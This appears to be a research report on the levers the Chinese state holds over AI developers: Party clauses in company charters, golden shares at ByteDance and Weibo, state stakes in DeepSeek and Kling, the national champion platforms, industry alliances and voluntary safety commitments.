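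Political connections were the best predictor of adoption among private firms. Lin and Milhaupt counted a firm as connected if a director or the chief executive had held a government or Party post at or above division level, the third of six ranks in the Chinese bureaucracy. Connected firms were 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to adopt, a large difference given that fewer than 6% of private firms adopted anything. Each percentage point of state ownership was associated with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points. By that measure, a stake the size of a golden share would make little difference.

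Political connections predicted whether a private firm amended its charter but hardly predicted which clauses it chose. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that many private firms amended their charters mainly to show loyalty. Economists call such an act a signal, because its value lies in what observers infer from it. The signal is noisy because nearly all the firms that amended their charters adopted the same symbolic clauses, whether or not the Party had any power inside them.

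Lin and Milhaupt still think the campaign was more than empty rhetoric. If the clauses had meant nothing, state-owned firms could have pleased officials by adopting all ten, but some negotiated with SASAC over several rounds of amendments. The firms that left their charters alone were not already following the template in practice, either. Public records showed only three of them consulting the Party committee first, though others may have done so without disclosing it.

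Lin and Milhaupt also doubt that the Party would ever let shareholders hold it legally accountable for losses caused by decisions made under political pressure.

### Later counts

Party clauses have since spread quickly among private firms. By the end of 2022, nearly 37% of listed private firms had amended their charters to set up Party committees, according to an update by Lin, co-author of both studies. Fewer than 5% had adopted clauses that gave the committee real power.

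A separate search of CNINFO, the official disclosure database, put the figure at almost 50% for the same year. The two counts nearly agree for 2018, at 5% and 6%, so the gap opened later. Different definitions probably account for some of it. The CNINFO search started from any charter that mentioned the Party, and it included financial firms, which Lin and Milhaupt left out. These differences may not explain a gap of more than ten points, and the two teams may also have classified different companies as private.

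The wider search is closer to Lin's figures on what the clauses contain. It found that 82% of the private firms that had amended their charters used standard wording based on the Company Law. The other 18%, or about 9% of all listed private firms, gave the Party more than the standard wording does. That is higher than Lin's figure of under 5%, but a clause can go beyond the standard wording without giving the committee real power. Additions were most common in finance (33% of amending firms) and property (27%), and rarest in commerce (under 8%).

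Regulation is a likely reason for the increase. CNAS notes that the China Securities Regulatory Commission's revised governance code of September 2018 mandated Party organisations in companies listed on the mainland. Chen and Lin interpret the code as also requiring listed companies to write Party provisions into their charters. But at least half of private listed firms still had no such provisions four years later, so either the duty is narrower than Chen and Lin suggest or the regulator has not enforced it. The revision came three months before the end of Lin and Milhaupt's study period, so it probably explains little of the 6% they found.

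Chen and Lin studied Chinese businesses listed in Hong Kong, a group that now includes several AI developers. Fewer than a third of the companies they examined adopted Party clauses early, and those registered outside mainland China were especially reluctant. Adopters generally accepted a Party organisation or some Party involvement in management decisions, but were less willing to give the Party control over personnel.

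### How investors reacted

Lin and her co-authors used event studies to measure how investors reacted to the amendments. They compared each company's share return around the announcement with the return expected without it, and attributed the difference to the news. Investors responded more favourably at companies where the Party already had more influence. They responded negatively to clauses that gave the Party control over personnel decisions.

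Lin's explanation is that a closer relationship with the Party brings a company both favours and interference. A company already close to the Party has less independence to lose by moving closer. The personnel result fits this explanation, since the right to choose managers is one of the most valuable things a company can give up.

These share-price reactions are limited evidence about Party committees. Investors had known about the campaign since 2015, so prices may have reflected some of its effects before individual companies made announcements. The prices also reflect what investors expected a Party committee to do, which may differ from what it did. And about 86% of the companies that amended their charters in 2015–18 were state-owned, so the campaign is a poor test of how investors would view a Party clause at a private AI company.

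Foreign investors may not have known much about the committees. Lin and Milhaupt cite a survey by the Asian Corporate Governance Association in which 20% of foreign institutional investors were unaware that Chinese firms had Party committees. MacroPolo cites another of the association's findings, that 3% of foreign investors considered the Party's role in listed companies clear and accountable.

### Whether Party organisations change how firms behave

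Other researchers have compared private firms with and without Party organisations. They found that firms with Party organisations tended to give more to charity, provide better social insurance for employees and do more green innovation. Some also found better financial performance and higher audit quality, which here means more reliable checks on a company's accounts, not audits of AI models. This research covers private firms in general, not AI developers.

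This correlation does not show that the Party organisation caused the difference. Larger firms have more Party members, so they are more likely to have an organisation, and they also have more money for donations and auditors. An owner who wants a seat in a people's congress may set up a Party branch and fund a school to improve their chances. Causation can also run the other way if local officials focus on setting up Party organisations in firms that are already doing well.

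Firms also do not always decide for themselves whether to set up a Party branch. In one prefecture in Hebei province, Party organisers targeted 360 private companies, and only nine owners took the initiative. The organisers had to persuade the rest, and officials denied government approvals to firms without a Party presence. If a firm set up a branch under such pressure and then raised its donations, the pressure could explain both.

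Statistical controls only partly solve this. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size, age and profits, but company accounts do not show how eager an owner is to please officials. A better test might be to compare firms that have three Party members, the minimum for a branch, with firms that have two, since the two groups should be very similar. But some firms deny having any members to avoid setting up a branch, so even that comparison would be unreliable.

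Another study by Lin and Milhaupt shows how much depends on what researchers measure. Lin and Milhaupt analysed the social credit scores of all 531 mainland-listed companies with headquarters in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba is based, as Kennedy and Mazzocco (2023) describe in *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private?*. Local authorities use these scores to rate how trustworthy a company is. Companies with political connections had higher overall scores, but only because they did better on the "social responsibility" part, which counts donations and awards from the Party or government. Neither profitability nor writing the Party into the company's charter made a difference.

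The result is a problem for studies that treat social responsibility scores as an independent measure of good conduct. If officials give the awards that raise a firm's score, a firm close to the Party can appear more responsible without treating its workers or customers any better.

### What the figures mean for AI developers

Very little of the charter evidence covers companies that build large AI models. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed in Hong Kong or the United States, and most of the start-ups were not listed anywhere during the period studied. iFlytek, which has traded in Shenzhen since 2008, was in the sample. China Telecom and China Mobile listed in Shanghai only in 2021 and 2022.

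The closest available category to AI is information technology, where 16.5% of listed companies had amended their charters by the end of 2018. That was one of the lowest rates of any industry, but the category combines state-owned and private firms and includes many businesses unrelated to AI. Firm size may matter more than industry. Large private firms that amended their charters adopted clauses similar to those of state-owned firms, while small ones mostly adopted symbolic clauses.

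A charter without a Party clause is weak evidence that the Party is absent. The games and internet company NetEase told US regulators that neither its own charter nor those of its operating companies contained any Party charter, although it has had a Party committee since 2013. NetEase is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and its parent is offshore, like those of several AI developers. US disclosure rules have had a similar gap. When Milhaupt and Lin wrote their letter in 2021, the draft rules covered only shares held by governments in the place where the listed company was incorporated, which for Alibaba is the Cayman Islands. They proposed that companies also disclose government shareholdings in the mainland operating company and whether directors sat on the Party committee.

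Even less is known about unlisted developers such as DeepSeek. Kennedy and Mazzocco note that unlisted Chinese firms often do not disclose their ownership or the role of their Party organisations, and that the government has restricted access to company registration records. They conclude that a Party branch could matter a great deal if its secretary has real decision-making power, or could be merely symbolic. Huang and Yeung (2026), in *Dual public and private governance of companies in China*, still describe the effect of Party organisations on governance as "poorly understood".

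The planned STAR Market listings should make some of this easier to check. If Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek list in Shanghai, outsiders will be able to read their charters and see whether each company has adopted only the standard wording or has also agreed to consult its Party committee before major board decisions.

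## Golden shares and state investment funds

The British government made golden shares well known in the 1980s, when it kept small stakes in companies it was privatising, with special powers that let it block unwanted takeovers. China officially calls them special management shares. The best-known Chinese cases are in internet platforms, some of which now also build AI models.

Chinese state bodies also make ordinary investments in AI developers through investment funds and state-owned companies. These stakes cost far more than golden shares, and most seem to give the state much less power.

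### From state media to private platforms

In China, the idea of golden shares began with state media. In November 2013 the Party's Central Committee adopted a broad reform programme that proposed trying out "special management shares" in important state-owned media companies. Publishers and broadcasters were becoming companies, and some wanted private investors. A special share would let the state accept private money while keeping final control over what the company published.

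Private websites, by contrast, had never belonged to the state. In the spring of 2016, the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio, Film and Television, then the media regulator, met the big online video companies. It advised them to sell at least 1% of their shares to state-owned companies and give the buyers a board seat and the right to review content. China National Radio and China Radio International were among the first potential buyers.

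Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016) describes Chinese commentators' arguments for state stakes in internet companies. Propaganda officials inside newspapers and television stations read material before publication, while websites mostly deleted things afterwards. One commentator pointed out that the government could not punish a website every day, or close it at will, without provoking a backlash. Zhu Wei, a communication scholar, saw the stakes as preventive because someone inside the company could stop a video before it went out.

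In May 2016 Arkansas Online carried a Bloomberg report that officials were considering a parallel plan for news, under which portals such as Tencent and NetEase would receive news licences in exchange for at least 1% of their shares and a board seat. News portals were not permitted to do their own reporting, but some outlets had recently published investigations into corrupt officials.

Officials wanted the state's representatives to monitor and block content, but to take no dividends and stay out of other business decisions. They had not settled who would hold the shares, and were considering state-owned companies with experience in the cultural industry or a new asset management firm.

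The CAC's 2017 rules on online news services, in force from June, required eligible providers to adopt special management shares and left the details to separate measures that the CAC would draw up. By October state investors had taken stakes of under 2% in two media start-ups, one of them the news app Yidian. Regulators were also discussing 1% stakes in Tencent, Weibo and Alibaba's video site, Youku Tudou. The official on the board would now have a say in the company's operations, which went beyond the 2016 plan.

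### How a golden share works

Golden share purchases follow much the same steps. A state-owned company, often one that exists only for that deal, buys new shares in the platform's operating subsidiary, and usually none in the offshore parent. The buyer then names a director to the subsidiary's board. A contract or the subsidiary's charter may also list decisions that need the buyer's consent. The buyers at ByteDance and Weibo both have ties to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls.

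Without the list of decisions, a buyer with 1% could not block any decision. Under the Company Law, shareholders of a limited company vote in proportion to their capital unless the charter provides otherwise. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, while changing the charter, raising capital, merging or dissolving the company needs two thirds. A shareholder therefore needs more than a third of the votes to block even these larger decisions.

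Each director has one vote, so on a board of three the other two can always outvote a single director. That director still sees the board's papers and can object before the others vote, and they will listen carefully to one who also speaks for the regulator. But a director has a legal veto only if the company has agreed to one in writing, and only over the matters the agreement mentions.

The US government also took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the president's consent for decisions such as moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing its name or shifting production abroad. The terms of golden shares reflect each government's concerns, which are factories and jobs in the American case and mainly content in the Chinese one.

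### ByteDance and the price of a board seat

The best-known golden share is in ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok. The two sides agreed on it in late 2019, though the company register recorded it only in 2021, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, which cites Reuters. The agreement therefore preceded the crackdown on technology companies that began with Ant's cancelled share sale in 2020, although the stake looked like part of that crackdown when news of it came out in August 2021.

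ByteDance completed the sale on 30 April 2021 (Euronews, 2021). The buyer, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, belongs to three state bodies, which BNN Bloomberg (2021) identified as the CAC's internet fund, the national broadcaster China Media Group and the Beijing city government's investment arm. The seller, Beijing ByteDance Technology, changed its name to Beijing Douyin Information Services in 2022.

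The state paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary. According to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*, the subsidiary raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan in the same transaction. Registered capital is the sum shareholders commit to paying into a company, and it can be far below what the business is worth. The state paid 1% of the new registered capital for its 1% stake, so it bought its shares at face value.

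The state paid no premium over registered capital for its stake in the ByteDance subsidiary, whereas an outside investor in a successful company pays a good deal more. At the state's price, the whole subsidiary would have been worth 200 million yuan, or about $31 million, although it held licences for two of the most popular apps in China. The investors in DeepSeek's second funding round in 2026 paid roughly 30,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. The comparison shows how unusual it is to pay no premium, but it does not measure how much cheaper the ByteDance stake was, because companies can set their registered capital high or low.

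The shares may have been worth less than the apps' value would imply, because Chinese internet groups often use contracts to move a subsidiary's profits to another company in the group, which leaves little for the subsidiary's own shareholders. Even so, 2 million yuan makes little sense as a financial investment by a national internet fund, a broadcaster and a city government, which got a director on the board in return.

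The state company could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, whom the South China Morning Post described as a government official. Sayari (2026), a firm that sells data on corporate ownership, notes that Wu joined Zhang Fuping, who was both ByteDance's Party secretary and its editor-in-chief. If the two men sat on that board together, as Sayari implies, they could outvote the third director. But Zhang was also a ByteDance executive, so it is not obvious that he would side with the state against his employer.

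ByteDance has consistently described the stake as limited. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg that the Beijing subsidiary in which the state invested handled only part of the group's video and information business in China, including some of the licences for it. A source in a Reuters report carried by NDTV named the services concerned as Douyin and the news app Toutiao, and said the stake gave the government no share in TikTok. A person quoted by BNN Bloomberg said ByteDance had negotiated for the state to invest in the subsidiary rather than in the holding company that includes TikTok and the other overseas businesses.

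The same distinction came up in the US Congress in March 2023, when a lawmaker asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Chinese Communist Party owned a golden share in ByteDance that gave it control of a board seat. Chew said this was wrong and that the Party had no voting rights in ByteDance (Business Insider, 2023). His answer was fair for the offshore parent but left out the Beijing subsidiary, where a state-owned company has a vote and a director.

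### Weibo and Alibaba

Outsiders cannot easily check the terms of ByteDance's golden share because the company is unlisted, whereas Weibo, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, has to describe its own to shareholders.

In April 2020 WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Weimeng, the mainland company that holds Weibo's main internet licence. WangTouTongDa can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto "certain matters related to content decision", in Weibo's wording, as well as certain future financings of Weimeng. The financing veto presumably protects the stake from dilution by a large issue of new shares.

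Unlike the 2016 plan for news licences, the Weimeng deal gives the state the usual financial rights of a shareholder. These rights cannot be worth much, because a 1% shareholder gets a share only of what remains after Weimeng pays service fees to the rest of the Weibo group. The price of the stake valued Weimeng at 1.07 billion yuan, then about $150 million. In 2023 Weimeng and a sister company paid $715 million in these fees, under contracts that pass on substantially all of the two companies' economic benefits.

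Weibo also controls Weimeng through those contracts. Four employees of Weibo or its parent company, SINA, own the other 99% on paper. They have given a Weibo subsidiary their voting rights, pledged their shares to it and granted it the right to buy them out. The state's company has not signed these contracts, so Weibo cannot vote its 1% or force it to sell, though Weibo can still win any ordinary vote.

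A golden share does not make a company state-controlled. Chinese rules largely reserve the licence for online video services for companies that the state owns or controls, with an exception for some older services. Weibo says that Weimeng does not qualify for a licence, even though it has a state shareholder that chose one of its directors.

Less is known about Alibaba. In January 2023 the CAC's fund took a golden share in a Guangzhou subsidiary of Alibaba's media business. Sayari traces the ownership from the CAC down to the subsidiary, which establishes who holds the stake, but the powers that come with it are in the charter and the shareholders' agreement.

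### Could a golden share stop an AI model?

Regulators created golden shares to deal with news and video, and the state acquired its stakes at ByteDance, Weibo and Alibaba before any of these companies released a public chatbot. Whether such a stake gives the state any power over an AI model depends partly on which company owns the model.

It is unclear whether the state's golden share in Beijing Douyin, a ByteDance subsidiary, gives it a say over ByteDance's AI models. The company's 2021 statement was about video and information platforms, and it has not made clear which of its many subsidiaries owns the models behind Doubao. If Beijing Douyin owns them, the state's director may see proposals about them that are important enough to go to the board. If another subsidiary does, the director has no formal say in how ByteDance trains or releases them, though he may have one in how Douyin uses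 them. At Alibaba, the golden share is in the media business, whereas the cloud division first developed the Qwen models.

The wording of the veto is another obstacle. Only Weibo's is public in any detail, and it covers content and financing. A regulator could reasonably argue that a chatbot's answers are content, since the public reads them on a platform much as it reads posts. That would give the state's company a say in what the chatbot tells users about politics. It would be much harder to argue that "content decision" covers whether to publish a model's weights, or whether to delay a release because the model is good at finding security flaws.

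The financing veto applies to money that Weimeng raises, but Weibo could fund expensive model training through its offshore parent. The parent has issued convertible notes, a kind of debt, in its own name and can lend money to its mainland companies. The state's company has no vote at the parent.

The CAC's 2017 rules, on which the programme is based, are also narrow because they apply to online news services. A company that only develops models and sells access to them does not obviously provide such a service, though a chatbot that summarises the day's news might count as one.

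No documented case shows the state using its veto at Weibo or its director blocking a decision at ByteDance. This is weak evidence that these powers have no effect, because, as with Party committees, a company that adjusts its plans in advance leaves no record. The CAC also rarely needs a shareholder's veto, because it can order app stores to remove a service, as it did with DiDi. A director gives the state early knowledge of what the company is planning. The available evidence suggests that this has helped the state supervise what people in China see on their phones, but not that anyone has used it to assess whether a model is dangerous.

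### State money in the model developers

Ordinary state investment operates on a much larger scale than golden shares. Investors with state ties supplied more than 90% of the capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a mix of national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds, and reports state involvement in the financing of both DeepSeek and Zhipu. When almost all the money has some connection to the state, having a state investor reveals little about a start-up. How the investor holds its shares and what its contract allows matter more.

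### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its first outside funding round in June 2026, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied a controlling share of the money himself, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes his decision to lead the round as the way he kept control of the company.

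Company records from July list two new shareholders in DeepSeek, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The national AI industry investment fund, a state fund, held 0.28% in its own name. The other outside investors took the unusual route of holding their stakes indirectly, through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, which held 8.52%.

The difference affects who can vote. The partnership, rather than its investors, holds the shares in DeepSeek. Under Chinese law, limited partners do not run such a partnership's affairs, so they have no vote of their own in DeepSeek. The national fund holds its shares directly and can vote unless DeepSeek's charter removes that right. The records contain no information about any further rights.

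证券时报 used the disclosures of two small listed investors to estimate that DeepSeek was worth between 320 and 350 billion yuan after the round. At that valuation, the fund's 0.28% stake would have cost between 0.9 and 1 billion yuan.

DeepSeek's second round, in October, was about twice as large as the first. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that registry filings in November showed 31 outside investors in a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan.

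Multiplying each state-linked investor's share of the partnership by 17.3% gives a rough estimate of what it owns. The partnership shares come from 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). The figure for the national fund assumes that it bought nothing more in October and that the new shares therefore diluted its stake.

| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate share of DeepSeek | Own vote in DeepSeek |
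|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.3% | No |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 0.8% | No |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.5% | No |
| National AI industry fund | None, direct shareholder | 0.23% | Yes |

China Mobile invested around 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek, some 4,000 times what the state paid for its board seat at ByteDance. It bought a larger percentage than the state did at ByteDance, but got no director and no vote. Liang Wenfeng controls the partnership's votes in practice because he owns 99% of its managing partner, Hangzhou Chengce (IT之家, *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, 2026).

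IT之家 puts Liang's direct and indirect holding at about 67.42%. That is just above the two thirds that the Company Law requires for the biggest decisions, so he could change DeepSeek's charter without anyone else's support. With the new partnership's votes, he controls about 85%. The national fund cannot block a decision with its 0.23% stake unless the charter or a shareholders' agreement requires its consent, and no such clause is on the public record.

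A direct shareholder still has more right to information than an investor in the partnership. Under the Company Law, a shareholder in a limited company may read and copy the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, and may ask to see the accounts. 杨 reports that investors in the October round received little information about DeepSeek. The national fund can therefore find out more than China Mobile, whose stake is several times larger. The fund would learn about a share sale or a new subsidiary from board resolutions, but probably not about the results of a safety test.

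DeepSeek seems to have had the stronger bargaining position in October. According to 杨, it vetted the investors, and those who asked for better terms were told there was nothing to negotiate. Some industrial companies had to invest through other firms' funds, and one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow that structure. State money gives the government no leverage as an investor over a developer that has more offers than it wants to accept, but the government can still regulate DeepSeek without its agreement.

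### Zhipu, Moonshot and Kling

DeepSeek's founder could dictate terms, but a start-up with fewer offers might have to give a state investor more. Zhipu is easier to follow because it is listed. Hong Kong's stock exchange generally makes companies end early investors' special rights, such as vetoes and the power to nominate directors, when their shares begin trading. Any such rights that a state fund had in Zhipu should therefore have lapsed in January 2026, leaving the fund with an ordinary shareholder's votes. The rule does not cover a golden share that the state buys separately in a subsidiary. Moonshot is still private, so the size and terms of China Mobile's stake there are hard to check.

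The best evidence of an ordinary state stake comes from Kling, the video-generation model of the short-video company Kuaishou. In July 2026 Kuaishou sold part of the Kling business to outside investors and, as a Hong Kong-listed company, had to publish the terms. Its *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) lists among the investors the China Internet Investment Fund, which is also behind the golden shares at ByteDance and Weibo.

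This time the fund paid the market price, putting in 400 million yuan for shares with a face value of 313,576 yuan, or about 1,276 yuan for each yuan of face value. Tencent paid the same rate. If Kuaishou sells all the shares on offer and issues all the planned staff shares, the fund will own 0.33% of Kling but have only 0.26% of the votes, because Kling's chief executive, Gai Kun, gets ten votes per share. He will have 3% of the shares and 23.6% of the votes, while Kuaishou will keep about 68% of the shares and 54% of the votes.

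For certain important matters, Kling needs the consent of investors who supplied more than half of the new money, which could reach 20.4 billion yuan. The CAC's fund supplied about 2% of the new money, and two Beijing city funds, one for AI and one for the information industry, put in 200 million yuan each. Together the three funds account for less than 4%, so they could block a decision only if many private investors also refused.

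This stake is closer to AI than any golden share in one respect, because the fund will be a shareholder in the company that owns the models. Kuaishou is moving the Kling models and the business around them into the company the fund invested in.

The agreement also lets Kling's investors demand their money back, with 8% annual interest, if Kling fails to complete certain steps within nine months of the last payment. One of the steps is filing its AI models or algorithms with the authorities where the law requires it. The CAC runs that filing system, so it oversees a procedure that could decide whether its own fund may ask for a refund. The CAC now has a financial interest in a company whose models it must judge, although the sum is too small to sway a regulator.

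## National champion platforms and industry alliances

The state can also influence AI companies in which it owns no shares. Between 2017 and 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose 15 companies to lead particular fields of AI, and newspapers called them the "national team". Ministries also set up industry alliances and standards committees, where many of the same companies help write the rules for AI.

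### The 15 companies

In November 2017, China's Ministry of Science and Technology named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek as the first members of its AI "national team", Meng and Dai reported in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'*. The State Council published its plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030 the same year. SenseTime, which makes image recognition software, joined the team in 2018.

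Each national champion had to build an "open innovation platform" that gave smaller firms access to its data, software tools and computing resources. In return, the government endorsed the company and opened some public services to it, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019).

| Company | Field | Named | What the state opened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Autonomous driving | 2017 | Space to test vehicles |
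| Alibaba | Smart cities | 2017 | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | 2017 | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech | 2017 | The court system |
| SenseTime | Smart vision | 2018 | Surveillance systems |

The ministry added ten more companies at a conference in Shanghai in August 2019. According to EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* (2019), they were Huawei (basic software and hardware), Ping An (finance), Hikvision (video sensing), JD.com (supply chains), Megvii (image sensing), Qihoo 360 (cybersecurity), TAL (education), Xiaomi (smart homes), Yitu (computer vision) and MiningLamp (marketing).

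In principle the ministry wanted one platform for each field. But SenseTime, Hikvision, Megvii and Yitu all worked on computer vision, so the ministry seems to have defined the fields to suit the leading companies.

### How a company qualifies

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019) set out the rules four weeks before the ten new names were announced. An applicant had to be technically strong, influential in its industry, able to serve outside developers, and willing to keep funding the platform, since the ministry expected companies to supply most of the money. It also needed a clear way of running the service that others could review.

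A company could nominate itself or be recommended by its provincial science department. The ministry then had experts question the applicant and give an opinion, but made the final choice itself. Some experts came from the advisory group for the national AI research programme and others managed existing platforms, so an applicant in 2019 could have faced an examiner from Baidu or Tencent.

The guidelines give a chosen company four tasks: to do research in its field, turn the results into products, share data and software, and help small firms and independent developers. None of these tasks involves testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing misuse.

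### Reporting and withdrawal

Each company must write an annual report on its platform and report "important matters", which the guidelines do not define. The provincial science department examines the annual report and sends it to the ministry. The province must also tell the ministry promptly about any problems.

Companies must also develop AI "responsibly" and follow the Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a Chinese expert group drew up. The guidelines set out no way to check compliance and leave companies to work out how to evaluate their own platforms.

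The ministry can close a platform if the company can no longer do the job or if the platform has a "negative effect on society". The second ground is broad enough to cover almost anything that embarrasses officials, but the American translators' introduction to the guidelines overstates the ministry's power by saying that it can act at any time for any reason. The ministry does not appear to have closed any of the 15 platforms.

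This is accountability by Bovens's definition, but the consequence is mild. A company that lost its platform would lose a title and some official help, but the guidelines would not stop it from selling the same technology. The guidelines also have no appeal procedure and do not require anyone to publish the annual reports.

### Public data and project money

The access that comes with national champion status may give the state more leverage than the status itself. DigiChina describes how Tencent's medical imaging service worked with a Shenzhen hospital to screen residents remotely for diabetic eye disease. iFlytek helped Shanghai courts modernise how they handle cases, and supplied speech recognition for high school oral exams in ten provinces. A company that has built a product on court files or hospital scans has good reason to keep officials happy, because they could end the arrangement.

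The companies also do some of the supervision. Alibaba's City Brain helps local governments manage traffic, energy and water supply, and Alibaba must ensure that its partners and outside developers follow critical infrastructure laws. The state relies on Alibaba to oversee these firms and report problems.

Research grants come with more precise conditions. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), a call for AI research proposals, required each proposal to cover every assessment target set for its topic. Each project needed one named person in charge, and the lead applicant had to sign an agreement with all its partners. These terms help the ministry hold a company to the technical results it promised, and they apply to any applicant, whether or not it runs a national platform.

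Conditions on state support have since become more demanding, according to *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*, a 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. A 2025 intellectual property plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute their patents and other rights to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. This gives the state a claim on what a company invents but does not involve checking whether the invention is safe.

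### Companies on the standards committees

Technical standards matter in China even when the law doesn't require them, because officials and customers can use them to judge products. DigiChina argued in 2019 that the platform companies had come to design the standards in their fields, since other firms had to connect to their systems. It described companies and regulators as jointly responsible for new rules on pooling data.

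The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave companies a formal role in writing AI standards in late 2024, when it set up a 41-member committee for the task. The committee covers model evaluation, datasets, large language models and risk management, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). Its members include one executive each from Baidu, Alibaba's cloud unit, Tencent and Huawei's standards department. All four companies run national platforms and were building large language models that the standards would cover.

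Companies have good reasons to help write standards, since they know how the models work and a standard written without them might be impossible to meet. Western standards bodies also rely on company engineers. But a company may steer a test towards things its models already do well, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has.

### The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

The largest meeting place for companies and officials is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Four government bodies, including the CAC and the science ministry, led its founding in October 2017. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, found that it had 567 named members as of March 2020, 511 of them companies. State-owned firms and government bodies made up nearly half of the vice-chairs but only 9% of ordinary members.

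The alliance runs conferences and training, and its working groups publish papers on subjects such as standards and intellectual property. It also helps hand out public money. iDeepWise, a small company, won the alliance's 2018 medical AI competition and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund.

Luong and Arnold found that some industry alliances also help with Party building. One in Guangzhou, for example, brokered agreements that bring Party officials into the governance of its private members. This does not show that the national AI alliance does the same.

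### The safety commitments

In December 2024 the alliance published a set of safety promises, and 17 companies signed. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. Signatories promise to:

- put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of AI risks
- test models before releasing or updating them, using red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses)
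- protect training data and users' data
- secure the hardware and software that their models run on
- tell the public what their models can do and what risks they carry
- research the risks of newer systems, such as AI agents and robots

The signatories match China's leading developers better than the platform list does. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) signed, as did China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Moonshot was not among the first 17 signatories. Eight of the 15 platform companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

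AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the text closely mirrors the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories, however, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below those levels. The Chinese signatories promise only to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to have measures for reducing risks, and nothing in the text commits them to hold back a model.

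The testing commitment also differs in emphasis. For large models, it prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in areas such as industry, health care and law. A company could do all this testing without checking whether its model helps people build weapons.

The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but nobody is assigned to check on them, and the text has no deadlines, required reports or penalties for breaking a promise. In February 2026 China Daily reported that an AI safety report had cited the commitments of the 17 companies as an example of voluntary action, but that citation doesn't show whether the companies have kept them.

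A newer pact has much the same form. In November 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, led 20 organisations in launching a self-discipline convention on AI agents. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), the founders include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Some of its eight measures concern security, trust and user protection, while others are meant to connect companies' agents to one another and spread their use in industry.

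### The World Internet Conference visits

In 2026 the World Internet Conference's AI committee visited six companies, the closest this part of the system has come to an inspection. The CAC organises the conference, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The committee's safety programme is directly concerned with frontier models, and its 2025 report warned that advanced AI could threaten international security and even human survival.

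The companies were Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and three security firms: 360, QiAnXin and DBAPPSecurity. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) reported in June that the visitors had looked at how the companies identify risks and organise their governance. The visitors concluded that the companies had controls at every stage from training a model to releasing it, including internal safety evaluations, red teams and content filters that enforce official values.

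The details that ChinaTechNews reports suggest the visit was milder than the "sweeping inspection" it describes. The article does not name any model the visitors tested or any fault they found, or say who they were. It is also hostile to Beijing throughout and contrasts Chinese control with American openness.

The committee was also close to the companies it visited. Its chief chair, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud, according to China Daily (2025). Its vice-chairs include a vice president of QiAnXin and the chief scientist of 360. In March 2026 the committee met in Beijing to discuss the outline of its next report on frontier risks. The World Internet Conference (2026) listed participants from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, 360, QiAnXin and DAS-Security (also called DBAPPSecurity). At least five of the six companies had therefore helped plan the research that the visits seem to have served.

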